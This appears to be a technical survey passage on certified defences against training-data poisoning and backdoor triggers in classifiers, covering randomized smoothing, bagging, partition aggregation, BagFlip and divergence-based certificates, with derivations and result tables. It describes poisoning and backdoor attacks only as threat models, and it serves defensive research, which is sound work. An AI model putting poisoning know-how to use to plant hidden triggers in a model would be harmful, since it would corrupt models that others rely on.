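Models trained on noisy images do badly on clean test images, so Weber and colleagues add noise to the test image as well. They compute this noise from a hash of the trained model's file, which is a random-looking number that a fixed function produces from the file. The same model always adds the same noise, so this step is part of f and doesn't affect the certificate. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding the test noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about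 80%.

They tested the method on triggers with an ℓ2 length of 0.1, which is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels if the trigger changes a single pixel. They counted only test images on which the backdoor had fooled an undefended model, so the undefended model's accuracy is 0% by construction.

| Dataset | Models trained | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the actual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
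| MNIST | 1,000 | 23–24% | 40–41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 24–25% | 43% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 9–16% | 30–39% |

On images without a trigger, accuracy fell by at most about four percentage points. A method without guarantees, which removes anomalous training examples, did better than smoothing against the actual attacks on MNIST, with 57% to 64% accuracy.

In these tests, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on only 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images, or 60 and 50 images respectively. The certificates cover only those images and assume that the pretraining was clean. With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 models, even a unanimous vote certifies a total distance of only 0.49, enough for 24 triggers of length 0.1.

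The guarantee also doesn't cover labels. It compares training with and without the triggers, using the same labels both times. If the attacker has mislabelled the images too, the certified answer is the one a model would give after training on clean images with the wrong labels.

A K-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the K training examples most similar to the input and returns their most common label. Weber and colleagues show how to compute its smoothed vote exactly in polynomial time, without training an ensemble, if similarity is rounded to a fixed number of levels. The method certified 33% to 42% of the backdoored test messages in a collection of emails, but less than 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where raw pixel distances are a poor guide to content.

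### Bagging

Bagging, a standard technique since the 1990s, trains many models, each on a small random subsample of the training set, and takes a majority vote. An altered example can affect only the models whose subsamples contain it. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) derives a robustness certificate from this.

Let the training set have n examples, and let each subsample consist of k draws with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once. Suppose the attacker modifies r examples, including their labels if desired. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, so a whole subsample misses them with probability

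s = (1 − r/n)^k.

Every possible subsample then falls into one of three groups:

| Subsample | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an original version of a modified example | 1 − s | 0 | 0 |
| Contains only unmodified examples | s | s | 1 |
| Contains a modified version | 0 | 1 − s | infinite |

The worst possible f puts as much of the winner's vote as it can in the first group, which disappears after the attack. The winner's vote can therefore fall to p_A − (1 − s). The runner-up keeps all its votes from the middle group and gains the entire third group, so its vote can rise to p_B + (1 − s). Writing Δ for the vote margin p_A − p_B, the winner stays ahead as long as

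Δ > 2(1 − s).

Substituting for s and solving for r gives

r < n(1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/k)).

The certified radius is the largest whole number below the right-hand side, which is

r* = ⌈n(1 − (1 − Δ/2)^(1/k)) − 1⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For MNIST with its 60,000 training images, k = 100 and Δ = 0.8, the right-hand side of the inequality is 305.7, so r* is 305. The attacker can replace any 305 images with anything at all, and the answer stays the same.

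As with uniform noise, the formula exists because the probability of the overlap is a simple function of the size of the change. Every subsample in the middle group has the same probability before and after the attack, so the number of possible subsamples, 60,000^100, doesn't matter.

If the attacker only inserts examples, the limit on r is n((1 + Δ)^(1/k) − 1), and if the attacker only deletes them, it is n(1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/k)). In the same example, these formulas certify 353 insertions and 957 deletions. Deletions do the least harm because they introduce no false examples that could favor the runner-up. A modification is a deletion plus an insertion. If the attacker can mix all three, the calculation has to cover every possible size of the altered training set, but in this example the radius is again 305.

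### Rounding terms and other ways to subsample

Jia and colleagues' full formula subtracts two small rounding terms from Δ. These terms arise because every subsample has probability 1/n^k and the proof assigns whole subsamples to each class. Jia and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight when both terms are zero and nothing is known about the training algorithm.

The 2020 framework paper by Chen, Li and colleagues removes the rounding terms and presents its radius as tighter. In the example, each term is less than 10⁻⁴⁷⁷, so the improvement has no practical effect. The framework's more useful contribution is to cover other ways of subsampling. One of them includes each example independently with probability k/n, which is masking noise applied to a training set. For modified examples, the condition becomes

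r ≤ ln(1 − Δ/2) / ln(1 − k/n).

With two classes, Δ is 2p_A − 1, and the formula is the same as the masking formula for text with a majority vote. In the example, it certifies 306 modifications, compared with 305 for bagging with or without replacement.

### Bagging in practice

The subsample size k controls the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For large k, r* is close to −ln(1 − Δ/2)·n/k, so doubling the subsample roughly halves the radius if the margin stays the same. With Δ = 0.8 and 60,000 examples, the radius is 1,013 for k = 30 but only 30 for k = 1,000. However, larger subsamples produce more accurate models, whose predictions tend to agree more often.

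With k = 100 and 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples. In that setting, 85% of subsamples contain no poisoned example, and a margin of 0.31 is enough to certify a prediction.

They used the same 1,000 models for all 10,000 test images and divided the failure probability α = 0.001 among the images, so the chance of even one false certificate is at most 0.1%. This guarantee is stronger than CERTIFY's, which allows that chance for each image separately, and it reduces the certified radius only slightly. After a further division among the ten classes, each bound may fail with probability 10⁻⁸, and a unanimous vote certifies 393 modifications instead of the 414 possible with unlimited models.

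Jia and colleagues also compared bagging with two earlier approaches on MNIST 1/7, which contains only the digits 1 and 7. With 50 poisoned examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the other two had 0%. One of these uses differential privacy during training. The other randomly flips the pixels and labels of the whole training set. Its certificate limits the number of changed values, and an attacker who entirely replaces one example changes 785 values (784 pixels and one label).

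Bagging's certificate doesn't improve when the attacker can make only small changes, because its proof assumes that one altered example in a subsample gives the attacker full control of the resulting model, even if only one pixel is slightly brighter. RAB's certificate does improve when changes are small, but each of its models trains on every poisoned example. Bagging also takes much less compute per model because each one trains on only k examples.

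Jia and colleagues significantly increased certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. As in the RAB experiments, this assumes that nobody has poisoned the pretraining data.

### Flipped labels

Some attackers can change only the labels, for example by marking legitimate emails as spam. Rosenfeld and colleagues defend against this by flipping each training label with probability q. With two classes, the labels are a list of bits, so the region-by-region calculation for bit flips gives a tight certificate.

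They also give a formula. The KL divergence between the noise distributions for two sets of labels that differ in r places is r(1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q). A general theorem says that a majority with vote p can't change while the divergence is at most −½·ln(4p(1 − p)). Combining the two gives

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q)·ln((1 − q)/q)).

A closed form is possible even for replacement noise if one accepts a smaller radius. At q = 0.1 and p = 0.9995, the formula certifies one flipped label, while the calculation by region, which is tight, certifies three. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the tight calculation typically certifies about twice as many flips as the formula.

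Flipping labels and retraining thousands of times would be expensive, so they restrict f to a model whose training is a simple calculation. A fixed network first turns each input into a list of features. The model then fits a linear function to the labels 0 and 1 by least squares and returns class 1 if the result for the test input is at least one half. This result can be written as a weighted sum of the training labels,

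α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

where the weights αᵢ depend on the features but not on the labels. One can therefore compute the weights once and reuse them for every random set of labels.

Suppose there are three training examples with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and labels 1, 1 and 0. The weighted sum of the labels is 0.8, so the model returns class 1. With q = 0.1, it returns class 1 whenever the first label stays at 1, which has probability 0.9. It also returns class 1 if the first label flips but the other two are both 1, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The vote for class 1 is therefore 0.909.

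With thousands of labels there are too many combinations to list, but the sum consists of independent random terms. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far such a sum is likely to stray, gives an upper bound on the losing class's vote:

P(sum ≤ ½) ≤ the minimum over t > 0 of e^(t/2) · E[e^(−tα₁y₁)] · … · E[e^(−tαₙyₙ)].

Here E means the average over the random flips. A computer finds the best t in a few steps. The method trains no ensemble and draws no samples, so the certificate has no failure probability.

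This also allows much larger radii than the four flips that 100,000 samples can certify at q = 0.1, because the Chernoff bound on the losing vote can be extremely small. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues used q = 0.0001. Certifying 23 flips at that noise level with their formula requires a losing vote below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸⁵. They had to use high-precision arithmetic to compute such bounds.

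In that test, an attacker who could flip up to 23 labels for each test image changed an undefended model's answer on more than 99% of the images. The smoothed model had 81.3% certified accuracy against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips among 50,000 labels.

The main limitation is that the model must be linear on fixed features. The features must come from another task or from the unlabelled images, because learning them from the labels would let the attacker influence them. This is reasonable only if the attacker can change labels but not images.

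### Deterministic partitions

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, remove the sampling without restricting the model. They hash each training example, in practice by summing the image's pixel values, and use the hash to divide the training set into fixed groups. They then train one model on each group and take a vote.

The hash depends only on the example, so inserting or deleting an example changes exactly one group and affects at most one model. That model may switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between their vote counts by two. The certified number of insertions and deletions is half the gap, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. If 900 of 1,200 models return "panda" and 100 return "gibbon", the gap is 800 and the certificate covers 400 insertions or deletions. It covers only 200 modifications, because a modified example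 may move from one group to another.

This certificate is a formula, and it is exact because the defender counts every vote. Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group and fix the random seeds. In the results table, the median certificate is the number of insertions and deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
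|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

On MNIST, models that see only 20 images each are wrong half the time, but together they are right on 93% of the test images. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from small groups. Increasing the number of groups from 50 to 250 reduced the certificate because the models agreed less often.

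Levine and Feizi state that their median certificates are larger than bagging's, but Jia and colleagues count a modified example as one change, while Levine and Feizi count it as two. Their certificate of 448 therefore covers only 224 modifications. With equal subset sizes and margins, bagging certifies more modifications. Dividing 60,000 examples into groups of 100 gives 600 models, so a margin of 0.8 is 480 votes. This certifies about 240 insertions or deletions, or 120 modifications, compared with 305 for bagging.

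The difference has two causes. First, in bagging, a modified example takes the place of the original, so it doesn't affect a second set of models. Second, several poisoned examples often end up in the same subsample and affect only one model between them, while the partition certificate covers the worst case, in which each one lands in a different group. Partitioning makes up for some of the difference because it needs no allowance for sampling error.

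For attacks on labels alone, Levine and Feizi assign images to groups without using the labels, and each model uses only its own group's labels, so a flipped label affects only one model. Every model can still learn from all the images. This raised the median certificate on CIFAR-10 to 392 flipped labels, from 175 for the linear method of Rosenfeld and colleagues. On MNIST 1/7, a specialized version had a certified accuracy of 95.5% even when the attacker could flip 5,952 of the 13,007 labels. This is probably because the two digits are so easy to separate by appearance that labels are needed only to identify which is which.

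*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines partitioning with bagging. One hash function divides 60,000 examples into 600 groups of about 100, and a second divides the same examples into another 600. The defender can then train up to 1,200 models, each on one group, and each example appears in exactly two groups. Ordinary random subsampling doesn't limit how many groups an example appears in, so some examples may by chance influence many more models than others.

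Chen, Li and colleagues also compute certified accuracy for poisoning by calculating the largest number of test answers that a single poisoned training set could change. The usual method certifies each test input separately and counts the successes, as if the attacker could choose a new poisoned training set for every input, when one set has to serve for all of them. Their certified accuracy is therefore at least as high as the usual one. The calculation is an NP-hard integer optimization problem with no formula, so they split the test set into small batches, solve each one and add up the results, which still gives a valid guarantee.

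## Why subsampling combined with noise has no known closed-form radius

Bagging keeps most poisoned examples out of each model, but it works no better when the attacker can make only small changes. Adding Gaussian noise to the whole training set masks small changes but leaves every poisoned example in place. Rose and Oprea therefore combine the two by drawing k random examples for each model and adding noise to those.

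Suppose an attacker moves 600 of the 60,000 MNIST images by an ℓ2 distance of 1 each, and each model trains on 100 images. About 63% of the subsamples then contain at least one poisoned image, so bagging alone can't certify a majority. Noise alone would have to cover a total distance of √600, or about 24.5. But 98% of the subsamples contain at most three poisoned images, and for three the distance is only √3, or about 1.7, which a moderate amount of noise can cover.

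The noise helps only against small changes. As Rose and Oprea point out, σ has to grow with the size of the changes, and once the noise hides the content of the images, plain bagging is the better choice.

### An average of 10^478 Gaussians

With n training examples and k draws with replacement, there are n^k possible subsamples. Each gives a Gaussian distribution centred on that subsample, and the noisy training set follows the average of them all:

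(1/n^k) · Σ N(S_U, σ²I).

The sum runs over every sequence U of k draws, and S_U is the list of examples drawn. The sum is a mixture distribution, meaning that one samples from it by picking a component at random and then drawing from that component. For n = 60,000 and k = 100, the mixture has about 10^478 components.

The likelihood ratio between the altered and the original training set is therefore a ratio of two such sums. The quadratic term in z cancels, as it did for a single Gaussian, because all components have the same σ. But this leaves a ratio of two sums of exponentials instead of a single exponential, and the region where that ratio exceeds a threshold is generally not a half-space.

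The difficulty already appears with two training examples and one draw, so the number of components is not its main source. Rose and Oprea describe the density of the mixture as intractable at first sight, but it simplifies for draws with replacement. The k draws are then independent, so the density is a product of k averages, each over n Gaussians. With k = 100 and n = 60,000, evaluating it at one point takes only six million terms.

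### Two training values

Let the training set consist of the numbers 0 and 5. The defender draws one of them at random and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and the attacker changes the 0 to 1. After cancelling common factors, the likelihood ratio at a noisy value z is

(e^(z − 0.5) + e^(5z − 12.5)) / (1 + e^(5z − 12.5)).

| z | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 4.22 |
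| 2.3 | 4.69 |
| 3 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.0003 |

The ratio rises at first because larger values of z are more likely to have come from 1 than from 0. It peaks at about 4.7 near z = 2.3. For larger z, almost every noisy value comes from the 5, which the attacker hasn't touched, so the ratio falls back towards 1.

The worst classifier returns "panda" wherever the ratio is below a threshold. With a threshold of 2, it returns "panda" for z below 1.19 or above 2.95, and "gibbon" in between. The "panda" region contains 93% of the noisy values from the original training set but only 79% of those from the altered one.

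Assuming a half-space would give a false certificate. If a classifier has a single boundary, with "panda" to the left and "gibbon" to the right, and returns "panda" on 93% of the original values, the boundary must be at about 6.1. Changing 0 to 1 then leaves its vote almost unchanged at 93%. A proof that considers only such classifiers would miss others whose vote can drop by 14 percentage points.

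### What is left of the three properties

The Gaussian formula relied on three properties: the likelihood ratio depends on one normally distributed projection, the ratio is continuous, and only the length of the change matters.

For the mixture, the likelihood ratio depends on how far the noisy examples lie from all the training examples, altered or not, and its logarithm is no longer normally distributed as it is with Gaussian noise alone.

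The ratio of two sums of Gaussians is still smooth, so each p_A has a threshold that matches it exactly, and the worst-case classifier never has to split a region.

The third property also fails in the two-point example. If the attacker changes the 0 to −1 instead of 1, the change is the same size but moves away from the 5. For the same p_A of 0.93, the worst region is then a single half-line, and the vote can fall to 0.77 instead of 0.79. The direction matters because it determines how much the altered example overlaps with the others.

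So nobody knows the worst poisoned training set in general. For any one poisoned set, a program could estimate the lowest vote by drawing noisy training sets and computing their ratios. But a certificate has to cover every choice of 600 images out of 60,000 and every direction in which the attacker could move each image.

### Hidden and visible components

Most of this difficulty arises because the classifier doesn't see which component the defender drew. Suppose the classifier in the two-point example also receives the index of the training value that the noisy value came from. If that training value was the 5, the ratio is exactly 1. If it was the other value, the ratio is e^(z − 0.5), as for a single Gaussian. The ratio no longer contains sums, and the direction of the change no longer matters.

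With the note, the vote can fall from 0.93 to 0.77 whichever way the attacker moves the 0. A classifier can ignore the note, so this bound also holds without it, though it is slightly pessimistic for the change to 1. For images, the bound probably loses little, because two typical MNIST images are about 10 apart in ℓ2 distance, or 20 standard deviations at σ = 0.5, so the noisy copy usually reveals which image it came from.

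Making the components visible gives a calculation that a computer can finish, but still no formula for the radius. Let w_s be the probability that a subsample contains s poisoned examples, each moved by ε, and let a_s = ε√s/σ. The worst classifier uses one threshold t for all subsamples, which has to satisfy

Σ w_s · Φ(ln t/a_s + a_s/2) = p_A,

and the lowest vote is the same sum with a minus sign before a_s/2. (When s = 0 the ratio is exactly 1, so that term is a block of probability that the classifier may have to split.) These are weighted sums of Φ terms, as in the combined certificate for text and images, and a program has to search for t. For the 600 altered images at σ = 1, the calculation certifies a two-class vote if p_A is above 0.79. This covers changes to the training images only, not to labels or the test image.

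*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* describes a related case in which showing the classifier what was selected does give a formula. The defender selects each pixel of a test image with probability q, adds Gaussian noise to the selected pixels, and shows the classifier which pixels were selected. The radius follows from the formula for masked text and a noisy image, with β^d replaced by q^r, the probability that all r pixels changed by the attacker receive noise. For q = 0.85, three changed pixels and p_A = 0.95, the radius is 0.50σ. This radius has a closed form because only one Gaussian distance matters, whereas a subsample of a training set can contain any number of poisoned examples, and the distance depends on that number.

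If the selection is hidden, a pixel with its original value may not have been selected for noise or, under discrete noise, may have been selected but left unchanged. Adding up these possibilities gives a ratio of sums that differs for every altered image. The paper avoids this by making the selection visible.

Privacy research has a similar mixture that is easier to analyse. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, studies how much a training method's results reveal about a group of m people. The method computes each update from a random batch and adds Gaussian noise to the update rather than to the examples. Ganesh treats everyone else in the batch as fixed, which leaves one Gaussian centred at 0 to compare with a mixture of Gaussians centred at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m, each weighted by the probability that the batch contains that many members of the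 group.

The worst case is known here, and it occurs when every member of the group pushes the update in the same direction by the maximum amount. The likelihood ratio also rises steadily, so a threshold on it gives a half-line again. But the ratio is still a sum of up to m + 1 exponentials, and no general formula gives the point where such a sum reaches a given value. Ganesh therefore computes the guarantee numerically.

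### A missing formula, not an impossibility proof

A closed form may still exist. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, say only that one is difficult to get for their mixture because the distribution is complicated. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also works numerically when it combines different kinds of randomness in training and testing. It says that the exact theory of such combinations gives no tractable procedure except when the randomness is all of one kind, such as Gaussian noise throughout.

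The distribution in plain bagging also has n^k components, but they fall into three groups and the radius has a one-line formula. A similar simplification that no one has found could exist for noisy subsamples, so the lack of a known formula does not prove that none exists.

No formula is known for the tight radius, but there are formulas for smaller radii. Zhang and colleagues derive one for their discrete noise from the KL divergence, and the same argument works for Gaussian noise.

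### BagFlip

BagFlip draws k training examples with replacement and applies replacement noise to them, keeping each feature with probability ρ and changing it to any particular other value with probability γ. It can randomize labels in the same way. It also adds noise to the test input when defending against backdoor attacks. The attacker may change up to s features in each of up to r training examples and, in a backdoor attack, up to s features of the test input.

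As with replacement noise on a single input, only the changed features affect the likelihood ratio, and the ratio takes a limited number of values, so the calculation is finite. Let t be the number of changed features in the drawn examples that show the attacker's value, minus the number that show the original value. The likelihood ratio is then (ρ/γ)^t.

This example again uses the 600 poisoned MNIST images, but with black-and-white pixels, one changed pixel per image, k = 100 and ρ = 0.8, so γ = 0.2. The test image is unchanged.

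| t | Probability from the original | Probability from the altered set | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or less | 0.164 | 0.008 | 1/16 or less |
| −1 | 0.320 | 0.080 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0.428 | 0.428 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.320 | 4 |
| 2 or more | 0.008 | 0.164 | 16 or more |

If we fill p_A from the top row down, the first two rows use 0.484 of it and contribute 0.088 to the vote after the attack. The remaining 0.412 needed for a tie comes from the third row. With two classes, any p_A above 0.896 therefore certifies all 600 changes. Bagging with the same k can't certify more than 414, even if the vote is unanimous.

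At p_A = 0.9, the formula based on the KL divergence certifies 368 changes. It is

r < −n · ln(4p_A(1 − p_A)) / (2ks(ρ − γ) · ln(ρ/γ)),

and it covers changes to training features only, not to labels or the test input.

### The recurrence and its cost

To compute the region probabilities, Zhang and colleagues first split the outcomes by c, the number of poisoned examples drawn, which follows a binomial distribution. Let T(c, t) be the probability of a difference of t given c. Each further poisoned example adds an independent contribution, so the table for c examples follows from the one for c − 1:

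T(c, t) = Σ T(c − 1, t − u) · T₁(u),

where T₁(u) is the probability that one poisoned example contributes u. With one changed pixel and ρ = 0.8, one example contributes −1 with probability 0.8 and +1 with probability 0.2. Two examples therefore cancel out with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

For d features, this preprocessing takes on the order of d³ + k²d² steps. The first term comes from counting the outcomes of a single example, and the second comes from the recurrence. On MNIST with k = 100, the second term is about six billion. The program also has to use exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, which makes each step slower.

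A relaxation makes this faster by ignoring subsamples with more than κ poisoned examples. The program subtracts their total probability from p_A, as if the winning class lost all those votes, and fills the remaining regions as usual. The certificate stays valid, and the computed vote is too low by at most the probability ignored. With k = 150 and 0.5% of the training set poisoned, κ = 6 ignores a probability of 0.000012 and makes the calculation almost 625 times faster.

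On MNIST, the relaxation cut the preparation time from 85 hours to 2. Plain bagging needed 16 seconds, and Gaussian noise on the whole training set needs no preparation because its radius has a formula. Two hours is acceptable because BagFlip prepares its table of radii only once, and training the 1,000 models took 16 hours. An earlier method that flips features without subsampling would have needed about 8,000 terabytes of memory for the full MNIST training set.

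Rose and Oprea avoid much of the remaining computation by counting only the features that the attacker changed. This reduces the complexity to O(k²s²) and gives the same certificates.

They also point out that BagFlip's certificate is for visible components, meaning that the proof treats the recorded indices of the drawn examples as part of the outcome. The certificate therefore covers classifiers that could use these indices. BagFlip's models don't receive them, so they may be more robust than the certificate guarantees. The bound is tight, as Zhang and colleagues claim, only if the classifier may use the indices.

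### Results and gaps

The table gives certified accuracy on MNIST when the attacker can change one pixel in each poisoned training image but can't alter the test image. All three columns use k = 100.

| Poisoned images | Bagging | BagFlip, ρ = 0.9 | BagFlip, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 90.7% |
| 0.5% | 66.8% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| 1% | 0% | 27.7% | 46.2% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 24.2% |
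| 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |

The noise lowers accuracy by a few points when there is no attack and extends the certificates to nearly four times as many poisoned images. But if the attacker can alter eight or more pixels per image, bagging does better than BagFlip with ρ = 0.8. When the attacker can replace images entirely and has poisoned 0.53% of them, bagging certifies 61.5%, compared with 39.2% for this version of BagFlip.

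For backdoor attacks, Zhang and colleagues compared BagFlip with RAB, which adds Gaussian noise without subsampling. On MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1, with 1.5% of the training images poisoned, BagFlip with ρ = 0.8 certified 96.5% and RAB 0%. But the setup favours BagFlip. Because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues treat a one-pixel change and a change of ℓ2 length 1 as the same threat, but a change of that length can also alter every pixel slightly, which RAB's certificate covers and BagFlip's doesn't. Subsampling probably still explains much of the gap.

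BagFlip's backdoor certificates fail on harder data. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, certified accuracy was zero even when the attacker could poison no training images and change only one feature of the test input. The certificates were also nearly useless on EMBER, a malware detection dataset with 600,000 training examples.

The method also can't use limits on the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of a change. It needs features with a fixed set of values, so Zhang and colleagues rounded MNIST pixels to black or white and CIFAR-10 values to four levels. An attacker restricted to a small ℓ2 change can still alter every feature slightly, so the ℓ2 limit doesn't usefully restrict how many features change. Rose and Oprea conclude that BagFlip can't certify more than bagging against such attackers.

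BagFlip also treats the label as one more feature, so it covers combined attacks on features and labels only when both have the same number of possible values and the same noise. This works for black-and-white images of two digits, but not of all ten.

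## Certifying such mixtures with divergence bounds

We can certify a vote over noisy subsamples by bounding how far an attack can shift the distribution of noisy training sets, then calculating how much that shift can change the vote. This doesn't require the exact likelihood ratio. In *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020) made this a general method for noise on a single input. Rose and Oprea apply it to whole training sets.

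### From a divergence to a vote

An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are using their likelihood ratio. It is the average of f(ratio) over samples from the original distribution, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the distributions are identical, every ratio is 1, so the divergence is 0.

Suppose we know that no permitted attack can push the divergence above τ. The base classifier sorts every noisy sample into one of three outcomes: the winner, the runner-up or any other class. Merging samples into outcomes can't increase a divergence, so the votes after the attack, (a, b, c), must also lie within τ of the original votes. The method therefore minimizes a − b subject to

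a + b + c = 1 and D((a, b, c) ‖ (p_A, p_B, 1 − p_A − p_B)) ≤ τ.

If the minimum is positive, no attack can change the answer. The problem has three unknowns, however large the training set, and is convex, so a standard solver finds the true minimum. One can also use several divergences at once, each with its own limit.

Reducing the problem to three numbers does not loosen the certificate. For any permitted (a, b, c), we can rescale the original distribution by a/p_A where f returns the winner, and do the same for the other two outcomes. The resulting distribution has exactly those votes, and its divergence from the original equals the divergence between the two sets of votes. Any looseness comes from τ, because the distributions within τ of the original include many that no attack could produce.

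The formula for flipped labels came from the two-class case of this problem, using the KL divergence. *CRFL* (2021) also uses the KL divergence to derive a closed form, for noise added to a model's parameters in federated learning, where many devices train one model together.

### Total variation, Rényi and hockey-stick divergences

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most τ, the winner's probability p_A falls by at most τ and the runner-up's probability p_B rises by at most τ, so the prediction stays the same when p_A − p_B > 2τ. Setting τ to the probability that a subsample contains an altered example gives the condition for bagging.

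The Rényi divergence of order α is log(average of ratio^α)/(α − 1), where the average is over the original distribution. It is convenient because it adds up over independent parts, such as the noise on separate pixels.

The hockey-stick divergence has an adjustable order β. For β of at least 1, it is the largest value, over all events E, of

P′(E) − β·P(E),

where P is the original distribution and P′ the altered one. The name describes the graph of f, which is flat up to β and then rises in a straight line. At β = 1 it equals total variation. Writing H for its value and taking E as the event that f does not return the winner, we get a lower limit on the winner's vote after the attack:

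1 − β(1 − p_A) − H.

The four noisy samples used earlier to explain the Neyman–Pearson lemma show how the divergences compare. The original input produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the altered input with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If p_A is 0.9, the worst classifier returns "panda" on the first three samples, and the probability of "panda" falls from 0.9 on the original input to 0.6 on the altered one.

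| Divergence | Value | Vote it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| KL | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Hockey-stick, order 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The hockey-stick bound is exact here, since 1 − 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6. The event that maximizes P′(E) − β·P(E) is the set of samples whose likelihood ratio exceeds β, and the worst-case classifier misclassifies exactly such a set. Setting β to that classifier's threshold makes the bound an equality. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for given values of p_A and p_B, two well-chosen orders are enough for a tight certificate, one to limit the winning class's loss of probability and one to limit the runner-up's gain.

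A certificate is tight only if it uses the largest hockey-stick divergence that any permitted attack can cause at each order. Nobody can compute this exactly for noisy subsamples, so Rose and Oprea use an upper bound instead.

### Pairing the subsamples

The attacker can alter up to m training examples, moving each by at most ε, but can't insert or delete any. Drawing the same k positions from the original and the poisoned training set gives two Gaussians, which have the same weight in their respective mixtures. For every f-divergence, the divergence between the two mixtures is at most the average of the divergences between the paired Gaussians. So one can bound the divergence between the mixtures by comparing each subsample only with its own poisoned version.

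That still leaves 10^478 pairs, but the bound for each depends only on s, the number of poisoned examples drawn. The two Gaussians in a pair are at most ε√s apart, and s follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n. Grouping the pairs by s leaves k + 1 terms:

τ = Σ P(s) · D(ε√s/σ),

where D(r) is the divergence between two Gaussians r standard deviations apart. For total variation, D(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1.

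Take 600 poisoned images out of 60,000, subsamples of 100, and ε = σ.

| Poisoned images drawn | Probability | Total variation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.521 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.614 | 0.037 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | 0.69 on average | 0.013 |

The products add up to about 0.29, so a vote margin above 0.58 is enough for a certificate. Without noise, every subsample with a poisoned image counts in full and the total is 0.63, so no certificate is possible.

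The noise also lowers the margin the models achieve, because they learn from degraded images. The noise therefore helps only if it lowers the required margin by more than the achieved one.

The drop in the required margin depends on the size of the changes relative to the noise. The table gives the vote needed with two classes, again at 1% poisoning.

| ε/σ | Total variation bound | Vote needed, total variation | Vote needed, hockey-stick |
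|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.62 | impossible | 0.9999 |
| No noise | 0.63 | impossible | impossible |

For small changes, total variation does as well as the full hockey-stick family, because the worst classifier's threshold falls among the subsamples with no poisoned image. The likelihood ratio there is exactly 1, so the best order is β = 1, which corresponds to total variation.

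With more classes, other orders can help even when ε = σ. Suppose the winner's vote share is 0.60 and the runner-up's is 0.05. The margin of 0.55 is just too small to certify the answer with total variation, which allows the winner to fall to 0.31 and the runner-up to rise to 0.34. A higher order limits the runner-up to 0.27, which is below 0.31, so the answer is certified.

The result is a yes-or-no test for a given m. Because m appears in all the binomial weights and no formula isolates it, the program finds the largest certifiable m by binary search.

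### The price of revealing the subsample

Rose and Oprea consider a classifier that also sees which examples the defender drew. When the data includes this information, the divergence between its original and poisoned versions is exactly the average over pairs used in the pairing step. Removing the information cannot increase the divergence. Their bound therefore equals the true divergence for a classifier that can see the subsample, but may be too large for one that can't.

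For example, suppose the training set consists of the numbers 0 and 1, and an attacker swaps them. If the defender draws one number at random and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the result, so the true divergence is 0. If the result also includes a note of whether the first or second number was drawn, the swap changes the first number from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0, so the total variation is 0.38.

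A certificate has to cover the worst attack, though, and an attacker has no reason to choose one that cancels itself out. Nobody has computed the loss for the worst attack on Gaussian-noised subsamples, but it is probably small for images as far apart as those in MNIST.

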